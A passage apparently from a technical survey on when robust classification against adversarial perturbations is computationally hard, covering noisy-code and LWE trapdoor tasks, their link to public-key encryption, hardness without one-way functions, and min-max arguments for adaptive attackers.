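This objection does not affect the equivalence, because Theorem 9.1 does not assume that ordinary classification is easy. We could delete the first bit and let the attacker leave every input unchanged, and the task would still be hard and yield a one-way function. We include the label bit to show that ordinary learning can be easy when robust learning is hard. One artificial example refutes the claim that whenever ordinary learning is easy and a fast robust classifier exists, an efficient learner can find one. But it is not evidence that robust learning is harder than ordinary learning in practice.

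Real data can contain something like the label bit. Suppose a hospital that treats mostly severe cases stamps its name on every X-ray. A classifier could do well by reading the stamp, and an attacker could defeat it by erasing the stamp. But the rest of the X-ray still shows signs of disease that a learner can pick up, whereas the rest of a sample in Theorem 7.5 is useless to any efficient learner. The example therefore supports the idea that real data can contain fragile cues, but it gives no reason to think that learning from the rest of the data is computationally hard.

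The pseudorandom label rule may seem even less natural than the label bit, but simple models can express such rules. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies a single threshold neuron that writes out its working one symbol at a time and reads back what it has written. Such a neuron can carry out any polynomial-time computation, including evaluating a pseudorandom function, with only polynomial overhead. So if one-way functions exist, no efficient learner can learn all neurons of this kind from inputs and final answers alone. A simple architecture therefore does not guarantee learnability, but this result does not settle whether any natural task uses such a rule.

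Garg and colleagues face a similar question about their signature-based classifiers, which resist efficient attackers but not those with unlimited computing power. Their construction modifies a natural learning problem, and they ask whether an unmodified problem such as image classification could have the same property. Degwekar and colleagues accept that naturalness is subjective, but they consider tasks built from noisy codes more natural than the one in Theorem 7.5, because the problem of telling noisy codewords from random strings arose independently of robust classification.

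## Noisy-code tasks and public-key encryption

The task in Theorem 7.5 contains a bit that gives away the label, and a learner cannot produce new samples of a chosen class. In Theorem 5.7, Degwekar and colleagues describe a task without such a bit. Its classes are a linear code and a shifted copy of that code, and it is hard to learn robustly if the learning parity with noise (LPN) assumption is true. Anyone who has seen enough samples can generate new samples of either class, so the task also works as a public-key encryption scheme.

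### A code and its shifted copy

A binary linear code is a set of binary strings that is closed under addition modulo 2. A list of parity checks can define it. Each check is a set of positions, and a string belongs to the code if it has an even number of 1s in every such set. The checks form the rows of a matrix H, and the code consists of all strings y with Hy = 0 modulo 2.

In Theorem 5.7 the strings have 8n bits and H has 2n rows. Write **1** for the string of 8n ones. A sample from class 0 is a random codeword, and a sample from class 1 is a random codeword with every bit flipped:

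D0: y, where Hy = 0

D1: y + **1**, where Hy = 0

When n = 900, the strings have 7,200 bits, H has 1,800 rows, and some set of 5,400 codewords generates all the others by addition. About 5,410 random samples from class 0 generate the whole code with probability above 99.9 per cent. The learner can then use Gaussian elimination to check whether any given string is in the code, and so classify every unaltered input correctly. To make a new sample of class 0, the learner adds up a random subset of the generating codewords, and for class 1 it also flips every bit.

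So the learner can know both distributions completely, and unlike in Theorem 7.5, the hardness comes entirely from the perturbation.

The universal attacker flips t random positions, where t = 2⌊√n/6⌋ − 1, slightly less than √n/3. For n = 900, it flips nine of the 7,200 bits. Nine flips are enough because an ordinary parity check covers about half of all positions. Each flip lands on a covered position with probability about 1/2, so the number of 1s in those positions is then equally likely to be even or odd, whichever class the input came from. The learner can form 2¹⁸⁰⁰ different checks by adding rows of H, but almost all of them also cover about half of the positions.

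### Sparse checks as a trapdoor

A check that covers only nine positions would survive, since nine random flips among 7,200 bits hit one of its positions only about 1 per cent of the time. It would also separate the classes, because a codeword has an even number of 1s in the nine positions and flipping all nine makes the number odd.

Degwekar and colleagues plant such checks in H when they draw the task:

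1. Draw a random matrix A with n rows and 8n columns.
2. Draw a secret matrix E of the same size, with exactly t ones at random places in each row.
3. Draw a random n × n matrix S and compute SA + E.
4. Let H consist of the rows of A followed by the rows of SA + E.

Adding SA to SA + E gives back E, so every row of E is a sum of rows of H, and every codeword passes the checks in E. But each row of SA + E is a noisy codeword of the code generated by the rows of A, so under the LPN assumption it looks random to anyone without the secrets. E is therefore a trapdoor, like the primes p and q in the Blum-Blum-Shub task.

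The robust classifier computes z = Eỹ for an altered input ỹ. Each of the n bits of z records whether one sparse check came out odd. For n = 900:

| | Class 0 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ones in z before the attack | 0 | 900 |
| Checks that one flip can change | at most 9 | at most 9 |
| Ones in z after 30 flips | at most 270 | at least 630 |

A majority vote over the 900 checks is therefore correct for every choice of 30 flips, and 30 is the distance ⌊√n⌋ stated in the theorem. The printed classifier instead outputs 0 if z has at most n ones. This looks like a slip, because E has only n rows, so z can never have more than n ones and the classifier would always output 0. The same miscount appears in the proof, which gives 2n as the number of odd checks for class 1. A threshold of n/2 fixes both, since t√n is below n/3 for every n.

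The table also assumes that no position belongs to more than nine checks. On average, a position belongs to 900 × 9 / 7,200 = 1.125 checks, and the chance that at least one of the 7,200 positions belongs to ten or more is about 0.2 per cent. Whoever draws E can count the checks for each position and redraw E if any position has more than nine.

### Why a learner would break LPN

The proof of hardness gives the learner H itself, which is at least as useful as samples. It then changes the experiment in two steps and shows that an efficient learner cannot detect either change.

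The first step replaces the rows of SA + E with random rows, one at a time. Each replacement swaps a noisy codeword for a random string, so a learner whose success rate changed noticeably would distinguish the two and break LPN. After n replacements, H is completely random and contains no planted checks.

The code is now a random linear code, and an attacked input from class 0 is a random codeword with t flips. The second step uses the LPN assumption again to replace this input with a random string. An attacked input from class 1 is generated the same way, but with all its bits flipped at the end, so it also becomes a random string. Both classes now have the same distribution, so the learner's success rate must have been within a negligible amount of 1/2 before the two steps.

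The trapdoor works only when the noise is low. Under a stronger assumption, a similar task with noise in a constant fraction of the positions has no fast robust classifier. Even at low noise, the task with the trapdoor tolerates only √n flips in 8n bits, a share that falls from 0.4 per cent for n = 900 to 0.0125 per cent for n = 1,000,000. The task in Theorem 7.5 tolerates 12.5 per cent at any length. Degwekar and colleagues say this difference is expected, since a code designed for decoding is easier to decode than a random one.

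### The version with learning with errors

Theorem 6.8 carries the idea over to numbers modulo q, with learning with errors (LWE) in place of LPN. Class 0 consists of the combinations sA of the rows of a matrix A, and class 1 adds q/2 to every coordinate. The trapdoor is a matrix T of zeros and ones with AT = 0 modulo q. Multiplying an altered input from class 0 by T cancels sA and leaves sums of the attacker's changes, which are small if each change is small. In class 1, any column of T with an odd number of ones adds a further q/2 to its sum, which reveals the class. (The published proof spells out only class 0, and T needs at least one such column.)

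Here the attacker may change every coordinate, but only by up to q/(4m), where m is the number of coordinates. For n = 100, the theorem sets q = 1,000,000 and m to about 2,200, so each coordinate may move by about 114, while the classes are 500,000 apart. The noise in the stated LWE assumption can exceed this limit, but for large n it almost never does, so an attacker that limits the noise to q/(4m) is just as effective.

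Gentry, Peikert and Vaikuntanathan showed how to draw the LWE matrix A together with its trapdoor T so that A is statistically close to uniform. This is an advantage over LPN, where nobody knows how to do the same and H only looks random to efficient algorithms.

### Encrypting a bit

To turn the LPN task into public-key encryption, the receiver draws H and E, publishes H and keeps E secret. To encrypt a bit b, the sender draws a fresh sample from class b and flips t random positions, which is the perturbation attack in this task. The receiver decrypts with the robust classifier. An eavesdropper sees H and the attacked input, and finding b from these is the problem that no efficient learner can solve.

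Michael Alekhnovich proposed a scheme of this kind in 2003, and Degwekar and colleagues describe their hardness proof as identical to his proof of security. In the simplest form of his scheme, the secret is a single sparse check. The sender encrypts 0 as a noisy codeword and 1 as a random string. The check almost always comes out even for 0 but does so only half the time for 1, so the sender has to repeat each bit several times.

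Robust classification requires more than decryption does. An honest sender flips positions at random, so with the classes of Theorem 5.7 a single nine-position check would decrypt correctly about 99 per cent of the time at n = 900. But one flip in the right place can make a single check fail, and a robust classifier must withstand even flips that an attacker could find only by knowing E, so the task needs n checks and a vote.

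Degwekar and colleagues sketch a general construction that might turn any task that is hard to learn robustly into an encryption scheme, and they name two ingredients that may be missing.

The first is a supply of fresh samples, which the task in Theorem 7.5 lacks. The receiver could publish a long list of labelled samples for senders to use. But the attacker in that task changes only the first bit, so an eavesdropper could look up the rest of the string in the list and read off the label. Light noise does not help either, because a codeword with nine flipped bits is still much closer to the original than to anything else on the list.

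The second ingredient is a way to sample the task together with its robust classifier, because the receiver needs the classifier to decrypt. For a natural task, such as classifying photographs of animals, a fast robust classifier may exist without anyone having it, in which case no one could decrypt the messages. The receiver also needs the classifier to be fast, which Theorem 9.1 does not require.

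A task with both ingredients may still give only a weak scheme. If it barely meets the constants in Theorem 9.1, the receiver could misread one bit in ten and an eavesdropper could guess six bits in ten correctly. Degwekar and colleagues therefore claim only "a certain weaker form" of public-key cryptography. They state no formal theorem for this direction, so the exact equivalence between hard tasks and one-way functions has no counterpart here. Researchers have also used public-key encryption, a stronger primitive than one-way functions, to build transferable attacks.

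### How hard LPN is

The difficulty of LPN depends mainly on the noise rate, the fraction of positions that the noise flips. In Theorem 5.7, the noise rate is about 1/(24√n).

| Noise rate | Known attacks | What it supports if hard |
|---|---|---|
| (log n)/n | Polynomial time | Nothing |
| 1/√n | 2^O(√n) steps | Public-key encryption |
| Constant, such as 0.1 | 2^O(n/log n) steps with a similar number of samples, or 2^O(n/log log n) with polynomially many | One-way functions; public-key encryption if attacks take well over 2^√n steps |

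The entry for 1/√n comes from a family of attacks that began with Eugene Prange in 1962. A simple attack of this kind breaks the example with n = 900. The learner picks 1,800 positions and uses Gaussian elimination to rewrite H so that each row has exactly one 1 in those positions. A row of E appears in the result whenever exactly one of its nine ones falls in the chosen positions, which happens about 22 per cent of the time. One elimination so exposes around 200 of the 900 secret checks, and one check is enough to classify attacked inputs with 99 per cent accuracy.

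So n = 900 illustrates the arithmetic but is not secure. The number of eliminations grows roughly as (4/3)ᵗ. For n = 1,000,000, t is 331, and this attack would need about 10³³ eliminations to find one secret check. The matrix H would also take up two terabytes, so the scheme in this form is only of theoretical interest.

Other noise patterns probably cannot provide much more security. *On Public Key Encryption from Noisy Codewords* shows that, if a conjecture in additive combinatorics is true, an attacker can break every encryption scheme of a general type over the binary field in 2^O(√N) steps, where N is the public key size or the ciphertext size, whichever is larger. The result covers schemes whose decryption error is a small enough constant.

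The main running times have not changed for some time. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, June 2026) lists the same two attacks on constant noise that Degwekar and colleagues cited in 2019.

*Decoding Balanced Linear Codes With Preprocessing* (2025) gives an algorithm that decodes efficiently at noise rate (log n)²/n after an unlimited computation has prepared some advice about the code. At this rate, a code can have a fast decoder even though nobody planted a trapdoor in it. The algorithm does not affect Theorem 5.7, because the theorem's noise rate of 1/√n is much higher for large n and its learner has to be efficient from the start. The result matters more for systems that use one public code for many years, since an attacker could prepare for a long time.

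### Does LPN rest on anything firmer?

LPN uses random codes, which could be much easier to decode than the hardest codes. For LWE, a reduction addresses the corresponding worry by showing that an efficient algorithm for random instances would also solve certain lattice problems in the worst case. *Worst-Case Hardness for LPN and Cryptographic Hashing via Code Smoothing* gave a first reduction of this kind for LPN, but only at noise rates too close to 1/2 to be useful for public-key encryption.

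Aggarwal and colleagues reached the rate 1/√n with a win-win argument. Suppose we have an efficient LPN solver and want to decode an arbitrary code. The code and a noisy codeword give a long list of linear equations in a secret s, a few of which are wrong. Adding up a small random set of these equations gives a new equation in s, and enough of these new equations form the solver's input. If they look random, the solver finds s. Otherwise, its failure yields a test that distinguishes them from random equations, and this test recognises noisy codewords of the dual code (the code whose members are the parity checks of the first).

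The older reduction needed the sums to be statistically close to random. This requires adding close to n/log n equations at a time, and their errors accumulate. The new reduction needs the sums only to be computationally indistinguishable from random, so it can add far fewer equations. For n = 10,000, it might add 40 equations, each with an error rate of 0.025 per cent, which gives sums with an error rate of about 1 per cent, or 1/√n.

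LPN at this rate is therefore hard if, for every pair of efficient algorithms, there is a code that the first cannot decode and whose dual the second cannot handle. This is weaker support than LWE has. Aggarwal and colleagues say that the assumption is non-standard and that, to their knowledge, nobody has studied it independently.

Recent AI results have affected problems related to LPN more than LPN itself. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard NP problem, takes time exponential in the number of variables. The obvious translation of LPN into 3-SAT turns $n$ dense equations in $n$ unknowns into a formula with roughly $n^2$ variables, and a running time of $2^{o(n^2)}$ can be far worse than trying all $2^n$ secrets. It is not public whether the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced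 on 5 December affect LPN.

The quantum attack that Anthropic found in November works on structured lattices, in which a few numbers determine the whole matrix. CIRG reports that Anthropic found no improved attack, quantum or classical, on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and that some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the theory behind these systems. The LWE task in Theorem 6.8 uses an unstructured matrix A, so the new attack does not apply to it.

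## Hardness that yields no one-way function

The tasks in the last two sections depend on cryptographic assumptions, and Theorem 9.1 shows that tasks like them must. But the theorem applies to a family of tasks only if efficient algorithms can sample the tasks, the tasks have robust classifiers, and one efficient attacker defeats every efficient learner. When one of these conditions fails, robust classification can still be hard, but the hardness may be useless for cryptography.

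### Labels from a random function

In Theorem 8.2, Degwekar and colleagues construct a task that defeats every fast classifier, and they need no unproved assumption to do it. They start from the task in Theorem 7.5 and replace the keyed function F_k with one fixed function g that no efficient algorithm can predict noticeably better than by guessing:

D0: (0, Encode(x, g(x)))

D1: (1, Encode(x, 1 − g(x)))

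The first bit still reveals the class, and the attacker still overwrites it. A classifier with unlimited time can decode the rest and look up g(x) in a table of all 2ⁿ values, even if the attacker flips an eighth of the codeword. A fast classifier would have to predict g(x), so it does no better than chance.

Functions this hard exist because almost every function is this hard. Suppose we flip a coin to choose g(x) for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ strings x of 100 bits. The probability that a given program predicts g with more than 50.0000001 per cent accuracy is below 2 to the power −3.6 trillion. There are only about 2 to the power one trillion programs of up to a trillion bits, so almost certainly none of them is that accurate.

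This argument works even if P equals NP. In that case one-way functions cannot exist, so the task's hardness cannot imply that they do. The premise of efficient sampling fails because each sample is a pair (x, g(x)), and there are far more functions g than efficient programs that could generate such pairs.

The construction also works for narrower meanings of "efficient". Suppose g takes n¹⁰ steps to compute and no algorithm can predict it in n⁵ steps. Then the sampler and the robust classifier both run in polynomial time, and the task is hard only for classifiers limited to n⁵ steps. The task still gives no one-way function in the usual sense, because a polynomial-time inverter can compute g and recover the class.

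### Slow classifiers for samplable tasks

Theorem 8.3 makes the task samplable, but it needs a one-way permutation, which is a one-way function f that maps the n-bit strings one-to-one onto themselves. It also needs a hard-core bit b(x), a bit that is easy to compute from x but that no efficient algorithm can guess from f(x) noticeably better than chance. The classes are:

D0: (0, Encode(f(x), b(x)))

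D1: (1, Encode(f(x), 1 − b(x)))

The sampler picks x first, so it can easily compute both f(x) and b(x). The classifier is given only f(x). As a toy example, let x be a number from 1 to 6, let f(x) be 3ˣ modulo 7, and let b(x) be 1 if x is above 3 and 0 otherwise. If the sampler picks x = 3, it gets f(x) = 6 and b(x) = 0. The classifier must determine from the 6 whether x is above 3. With a very large prime in place of 7, this kind of problem has long seemed infeasible. A slow classifier can still try every x, and because f is one-to-one, only one x gives the f(x) it was given.

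The noisy-code task also has a samplable version with no fast robust classifier (Theorem 5.6). The classes are again a code and its shifted copy, but the code consists of all sums of rows of a random n × 8n matrix A, with no planted sparse checks. The attacker flips a constant fraction of the positions at random.

Ordinary LPN is not enough to prove this task hard, because a fast classifier might depend on A in a way that no efficient algorithm could discover. Degwekar and colleagues therefore assume "LPN with preprocessing", under which no efficient test can distinguish noisy codewords from random strings, even with polynomial-length advice computed from A in unlimited time. If the advice is the best fast classifier for A, that classifier must treat an attacked input from class 0 like a random string. Flipping every bit of a random string gives another random string, so the classifier treats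 attacked inputs from class 1 the same way.

Sparse checks do not help here, even with unlimited time to find them. For n = 1,000, the sparsest check in a random code of this kind covers about 140 of the 8,000 positions. If the attacker flips 10 per cent of the bits, that check separates the classes with an advantage of less than one in a trillion.

The formal theorem lets the attacker flip up to 2n bits, a quarter of the string, which is too many for any robust classifier to exist. Each codeword typically has a member of the other class within about 2.4n flips, so flipping about 1.2n bits in each can turn both into the same string. The paper's informal version uses 10 per cent noise, or 0.8n flips, and a slow robust classifier exists at that level.

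With that correction, Theorem 9.1 applies to both samplable tasks, but it yields the same kind of cryptography they were built from. The first task is built from a one-way permutation, and the second from LPN at constant noise, which was already known to give one-way functions.

### Samples that do not determine the answer

Some robust learning problems stay impossible however much data the learner gets. Gourdeau and colleagues require a learner to succeed for every input distribution, and they judge its answer by the true label of the altered input, whereas the definition used for Theorem 9.1 uses the label of the original input. They proved that, under their definition, no non-trivial class of functions is robustly learnable, even if the attacker may flip only one bit. A class is trivial if it contains only one function, or two functions that disagree on every input. *Sample Complexity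 of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) states that a class is efficiently robustly learnable for all distributions exactly when it is trivial.

Two functions are enough to show the problem. Let f₁ output the first bit of a string and f₂ the second, and suppose that every sample is the string 00. Both functions label it 0, so the learner cannot tell from any number of samples which function is correct. The attacker flips the first bit and submits 10. The true label of 10 is 1 under f₁ and 0 under f₂, so any answer is wrong for one of the two functions.

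The same thing happens for any two functions that agree on some inputs and disagree on others. Flipping one bit at a time can turn an input where they agree into one where they disagree, so some single flip must lead from agreement to disagreement. If every sample is the input just before that flip, the learner cannot tell which function gives the right answer on the input just after it.

A robust classifier exists in this example because the true function makes no mistakes by this standard. But the attacked input is 10 under both functions, so even an observer with unlimited time has only an even chance of guessing its label. The proof of Theorem 9.1 requires attacked inputs from the two classes to be statistically far apart, but here they are identical.

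The difficulty disappears if the classifier's answer on a changed input is judged against the original input's label rather than the changed input's true label, because a classifier that always answers 0 is then perfectly robust. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* notes that guarantees for every distribution are possible under this standard. Garg and colleagues point out that the two standards agree when small changes never alter the true label, which they consider realistic for images and voice recordings.

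Gourdeau and colleagues also found a task where more data would help, but the learner needs too much of it. The task is to learn a monotone conjunction, which outputs 1 if all the bits in some fixed set are 1, and 0 otherwise. If the set has 40 bits and the inputs are uniformly random, only about one input in a trillion has the label 1. A learner with a million samples will almost certainly get only examples labelled 0, so it cannot identify the 40 bits. An attacker who knows the set and can flip up to 20 bits can turn all 40 into 1s on about 56 per cent of inputs, and the learner cannot detect that the label has changed.

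In general, monotone conjunctions are not robustly learnable from polynomially many uniform samples if the number of allowed flips grows faster than log n. If it grows at most in proportion to log n, they are learnable, because the attacker can change the output from 0 to 1 only for fairly short conjunctions, and those output 1 often enough for a learner to see examples.

The premises of Theorem 9.1 rule out a shortage of this size, because the counting theorem shows that a learner with unlimited time needs at most polynomially many samples for any samplable family.

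### A different hard function for each learner

The hard tasks that Gourdeau and colleagues build with a repetition code need only worst-case hardness in Valiant's model, where each efficient learner fails on some function and some input distribution. Applebaum, Barak and Xiao explain in *On Basing Lower-Bounds for Learning on Worst-Case Assumptions* why this kind of hardness may not give one-way functions. The hard function may differ for each learner, so there may be no single distribution over functions that defeats them all. The hard inputs may also come from a distribution that no efficient algorithm can sample.

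The hardness of learning is more closely related to a weaker object, the auxiliary-input one-way function, which has a public parameter z and appeared in the discussion of learners that succeed on every task. The values of z on which an inverter fails may differ from one inverter to the next. The designer of an encryption scheme has to choose z before knowing the attacker, and for any z there may be an attacker who succeeds. Applebaum and colleagues show that small circuits are hard to learn if such functions exist.

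A conditional result holds in the other direction. It applies if an efficient algorithm could solve some problem L by calling a learner for small circuits, possibly many times but in only a constant number of rounds. In that case, auxiliary-input one-way functions exist if L is hard in the worst case, and ordinary one-way functions exist if L is hard on average.

The proof replaces the learner with an inverter. Given an instance z of L, the algorithm for L queries the learner on a circuit that turns random bits r into an example x and its label y. To label a new x, the inverter finds random bits r′ that produce x, and the circuit computes the label for r′. In the simplest case, x determines y, so this label is correct even if r′ differs from r. If an inverter worked for every z, L would be easy, so if L is hard, every inverter fails for some z. If L is hard on average, we can draw z at random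 and include it in the function's output, which gives an ordinary one-way function.

When the labels are noisy, the proof takes a majority vote over |z|/ε² random inverses for each input. For a 100-bit instance and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 inverses.

These results also suggest why nobody has proved that learning is hard if P differs from NP. A proof that used a learner in this way to solve an NP-complete problem would show that average-case hardness in NP implies one-way functions, which would be a major breakthrough. Applebaum and colleagues show that if the proof used the learner in a more restricted way, the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that extends NP, would collapse to its second level. Most complexity theorists consider this unlikely.

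### Inputs that nobody can sample

In *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate*, Xiao (2010) studied unsamplable inputs separately. He constructed an oracle, a black box that every algorithm may query, relative to which learning is easy for all samplable inputs but hard for some unsamplable ones.

For each length n, the oracle hides a random n-bit string z and a random set of about 2^(n/2) strings, each assigned a random bit. If a query has the form (z, x) with x in the set, the oracle returns x's bit. It returns 0 for every other query. A second part of the oracle solves any problem that needs only a polynomial amount of memory, so the hidden bits are the only source of difficulty.

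Anyone who knows z can compute the label of any x with one query. The learner receives labelled strings from the hidden set, but not z. With n = 100, the set has about 10¹⁵ members, so a new input is almost certainly one the learner has not seen. Its label is a fresh random bit, and the chance that a given query contains the right z is about one in 10³⁰. The learner therefore does essentially no better than guessing.

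A samplable distribution avoids this difficulty because an efficient sampler can reach only a few members of the hidden set with noticeable probability, and a short table of those members describes the oracle well enough for the learner. Relative to this oracle, an efficient algorithm can even learn to generate new samples from any samplable distribution. Xiao shows that such an algorithm could invert every efficient circuit, so there are no one-way functions, not even auxiliary-input ones.

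The oracle can also be used to build a robust classification task. If the hidden labels replace F_k in Theorem 7.5 and x comes from the hidden set, a fast classifier that knows z still classifies correctly when an eighth of the codeword is flipped. As before, an attacker can make every efficient learner fail by overwriting only the first bit. Relative to this oracle, the task satisfies every premise of Theorem 9.1 except efficient sampling, yet no one-way function exists.

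Many proofs in complexity theory would still work if every algorithm could query the same oracle. Xiao's result means that no such proof can remove the sampling premise. The result does not establish whether real data come from samplable distributions, but Xiao considers this a reasonable assumption, arguing that physical processes are themselves efficient computations.

### When attackers face the hard problem

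Garg and colleagues instead limit the attacker's computing power. They prove (Theorem 18) that any gap between what efficient and unlimited attackers can achieve, like the one in their signature-based tasks, requires hard problems in NP.

Suppose an efficient learner trains a classifier h on a samplable task. Suppose also that efficient attackers, who may query h, fool it with probability at most α, while an attacker with unlimited time fools it with probability at least β. If the gap ε = β − α is at least 1/nᶜ for some constant c, and it is easy to check whether two inputs are within the allowed distance, then some efficient algorithm generates logical formulas that almost always have a solution, but efficient algorithms find one only with negligible probability.

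The proof builds the formulas in stages. The numbers below are for α = 0.1, β = 0.5 and n = 100.

1. Train a classifier h, draw a fresh input x with label y, and write the conditions "x′ is within the allowed distance of x" and "h(x′) ≠ y" as a formula. By the Cook–Levin theorem, a formula can express any condition that is easy to check. A solution contains a bad input, so at least 50 per cent of these formulas are solvable, but efficient algorithms solve at most 10 per cent of them.
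2. Combine n/ε² = 625 such formulas into one that asks for solutions to at least 30 per cent of them, or 188. On average at least 312 are solvable, so the combined formula almost always has a solution.
3. An efficient algorithm solves the combined formula at most one time in three. If it did better, it would solve more than 10 per cent of the individual formulas on average. We could then hide a new formula at a random place among 624 others and solve it with probability above 10 per cent, which contradicts the first step.
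4. Ask for solutions to 2n/ε = 500 combined formulas at once. If an algorithm worked on each separately, it would succeed with probability at most 1/3⁵⁰⁰. An algorithm might do better by working on them together, but a known theorem about puzzles with checkable solutions shows that its chance is still negligible.

The final formula almost always has a solution, but the algorithm that generates the formula does not produce one. It has the training data, h, x and y, but finding x′ would take a successful attack. The obvious candidate for a one-way function maps the algorithm's random bits to the formula. Inverting this function means finding random bits that produce the same formula, and those bits do not help to solve it. The function could therefore be easy to invert even though the formulas are hard to solve.

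In Theorem 9.1, by contrast, the sampler picks the class bit before it runs the attacker, so it already has the answer. The sampler needs an efficient attacker that succeeds, but Theorem 18 assumes that efficient attackers fail.

In the signature-based tasks, the sampler generates the signing key, so it could provide the answers by using the key to write a valid signature. But secure signatures already imply one-way functions, so these tasks give nothing new. A different task with the same gap might have no such key.

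### Would one-way functions follow from the gap?

Garg and colleagues end by asking whether a gap of this kind implies one-way functions. In the general setting of Theorem 18, a positive answer would also settle the older question of whether average-case hardness in NP implies one-way functions, because a simple task turns any such hardness into a gap.

Suppose an efficient algorithm generates formulas that are solvable noticeably more often than any efficient algorithm can solve them. Each input contains a class bit, a formula and a blank space, and an error-correcting code protects the class bit and the formula. The classifier outputs 1 if the class bit is 1 or the space contains a solution to the formula, and 0 otherwise. The attacker may rewrite the whole space. In class 0, it can fool the classifier exactly when it can solve the formula, so an attacker with unlimited computing power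 succeeds noticeably more often than any efficient one.

Apart from technical differences between definitions, such formulas exist if NP is hard on average, because an efficient algorithm that found nearly all existing solutions could also tell, with few errors, which formulas are solvable. Average-case hardness in NP therefore implies a gap of the kind in Theorem 18. If every such gap implied one-way functions, Pessiland, the world where NP is hard on average but one-way functions do not exist, would be impossible.

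The classifier in the example is needlessly weak, since one that read only the class bit would be fully robust. The argument therefore does not rule out that one-way functions follow from a task on which every efficiently learned classifier has the gap.

Hirahara and Nanashima (2026), in *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, still describe the exclusion of Pessiland as a central open question. They narrowed it down to two versions of the same learning problem. A learner gets labelled examples from an unknown distribution and has to distinguish two cases:

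- A fast program of length s predicts the labels almost perfectly.
- No program of length up to σ × s predicts them much better than chance.

The problem gets easier as the factor σ grows, because the two cases are further apart. How large σ must be depends on ℓ, the "advice complexity" of the examples. This is roughly the number of bits that an algorithm needs, besides its random bits, to generate one example. For instance, pairs (x, g(x)) with a random function g have ℓ = 1, because the algorithm can draw x itself and needs only the bit g(x) as advice, although a full description of g takes 2ⁿ bits.

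For large ℓ, the results are:

- NP is hard on average if and only if this problem is hard on average with a factor slightly below ℓ, written ℓ^(1−o(1)).
- One-way functions exist if and only if it is hard on average with a factor of C × ℓ, for a suitable constant C. (These functions may be hard to invert only at infinitely many input lengths.)

Pessiland therefore exists if and only if the problem is hard at the first factor and easy at the second. Before this work, the same method gave a lower factor of ℓ^α for some small constant α. For ℓ = 1,000,000, increasing the exponent from 0.1 to 0.9 would raise the factor from about 4 to about 250,000.

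The factor of C × ℓ comes from storing training data. If one-way functions do not exist, a learner that samples short programs needs a number of examples proportional to s. A program can store these examples and run the learner on them to predict new labels. With the random bits fixed in advance, each example takes about ℓ bits to store, so the program's length is proportional to ℓ × s. If the learner succeeds, a program of this length exists and the second case is impossible. We can therefore distinguish the cases by testing whether the learner succeeds.

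Hirahara and Nanashima take the small gap between the factors as a sign that Pessiland is very unlikely to exist, but they say it is unclear whether a proof is close. Their hardness result for NP relies on a theorem about logical formulas that is already close to the best possible under standard beliefs. On the one-way function side, a reduction that fixes all its queries to the learner in advance almost certainly cannot close the gap, because if such a reduction (of the usual type) worked for an NP-complete problem, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. They suggest trying reductions that choose each query after seeing the earlier answers, as boosting algorithms do when they combine weak classifiers into a strong one.

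## Attackers that adapt to the classifier

If one-way functions do not exist, then for each efficient attacker fixed in advance, some efficient learner produces a classifier that withstands it, but different attackers may need different learners. Security requires a single learner whose classifier withstands every efficient attacker. This stronger requirement matters because a real attacker usually acts after the classifier is deployed, and can query it or study a copy before choosing a perturbation.

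Only one of the two statements holds in the earlier toy example, where the attacker may flip one of three copies of the label and each classifier reads only one. If an attacker always flips the same copy, a classifier can beat it by reading another, but every classifier here fails against the attacker that flips the copy it reads.

This gap closes when both sides choose at random. A classifier that picks a copy at random after the attack is wrong one time in three, whatever the attacker does, and an attacker that flips a random copy succeeds equally often, whichever copy the classifier reads. The two rates agree because of John von Neumann's 1928 min-max theorem, which applies to every finite game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, as long as both sides may choose at random and neither sees the other's choice.

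### Merging adaptive attackers into one

Degwekar and colleagues point out that the min-max theorem can turn an adaptive attacker into a kind of universal one. Suppose that an efficient attacker with query access makes every efficient classifier err at least 40 per cent of the time. Then for every time limit T, some attacker fools all classifiers that run in time T, without looking at any of them. They cite standard results for this, and the argument runs roughly as follows, with the size of a circuit (its number of logic gates) as the measure of time:

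1. Set up a game between attackers and classifiers of size at most T. The attacker's payoff is the probability that the classifier mislabels the attacked input.
2. Take any random mixture of these classifiers. It is itself a randomised classifier, so the adaptive attacker makes it err 40 per cent of the time. Now give the attacker its own copy of the mixture (or of a large random sample from it) to query. The attacker no longer needs to look at its opponent.
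3. Every mixture of classifiers therefore loses to some attacker that does not look. By the min-max theorem, some mixture of attackers does equally well against every classifier in the game.
4. Draw attackers at random from this mixture and keep only those. With enough draws, their average success against every classifier is close to that of the full mixture.

Step 2 works only if the adaptive attacker also beats randomised classifiers. In the toy example, the adaptive attacker always beats a classifier that reads a fixed copy, but it beats one that reads a random copy only one time in three, and the merged attacker can do no better.

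The number of draws in step 4 depends on the number of classifiers. About 44 million bits are enough to describe a circuit with a million gates, so there are at most 2 to the power 44 million such circuits. With 1.6 billion draws, the drawn attackers' average success is within ten percentage points of the full mixture's against every one of these circuits. The merged attacker has to store all 1.6 billion attackers, each of which contains at least one classifier of up to a million gates. It can therefore need more than 10¹⁵ gates, a billion times as many as any classifier it fools.

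### Why the merged attacker gives no one-way function

Degwekar and colleagues say without explanation that such an attacker is not enough to build a one-way function. The reason is that the function f in the proof of Theorem 9.1 runs the attacker, so f takes at least as long to compute as the attacker does. If the attacker is slower than the classifiers it fools, the proof shows only that f is hard to invert for algorithms faster than f itself.

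Cryptography needs the reverse, since someone who encrypts a message in a millisecond wants it to stay secret from an eavesdropper who computes for years. Raising T does not help, because the merged attacker grows with it. If T is n⁵ and merging squares the size, computing f takes about n¹⁰ steps, and an inverter that runs equally long might succeed.

A large circuit can fool smaller ones without any unproved assumption. Suppose a program stores 1.6 billion random 100-bit strings, which takes 20 gigabytes, and outputs one of them at random. The distribution of its output is almost as far as possible from that of a truly random 100-bit string, since the list contains fewer than one in 10²⁰ of all such strings. But by the same counting argument as in step 4, for nearly every such list, no test with a million gates distinguishes the two distributions with an advantage above 0.1.

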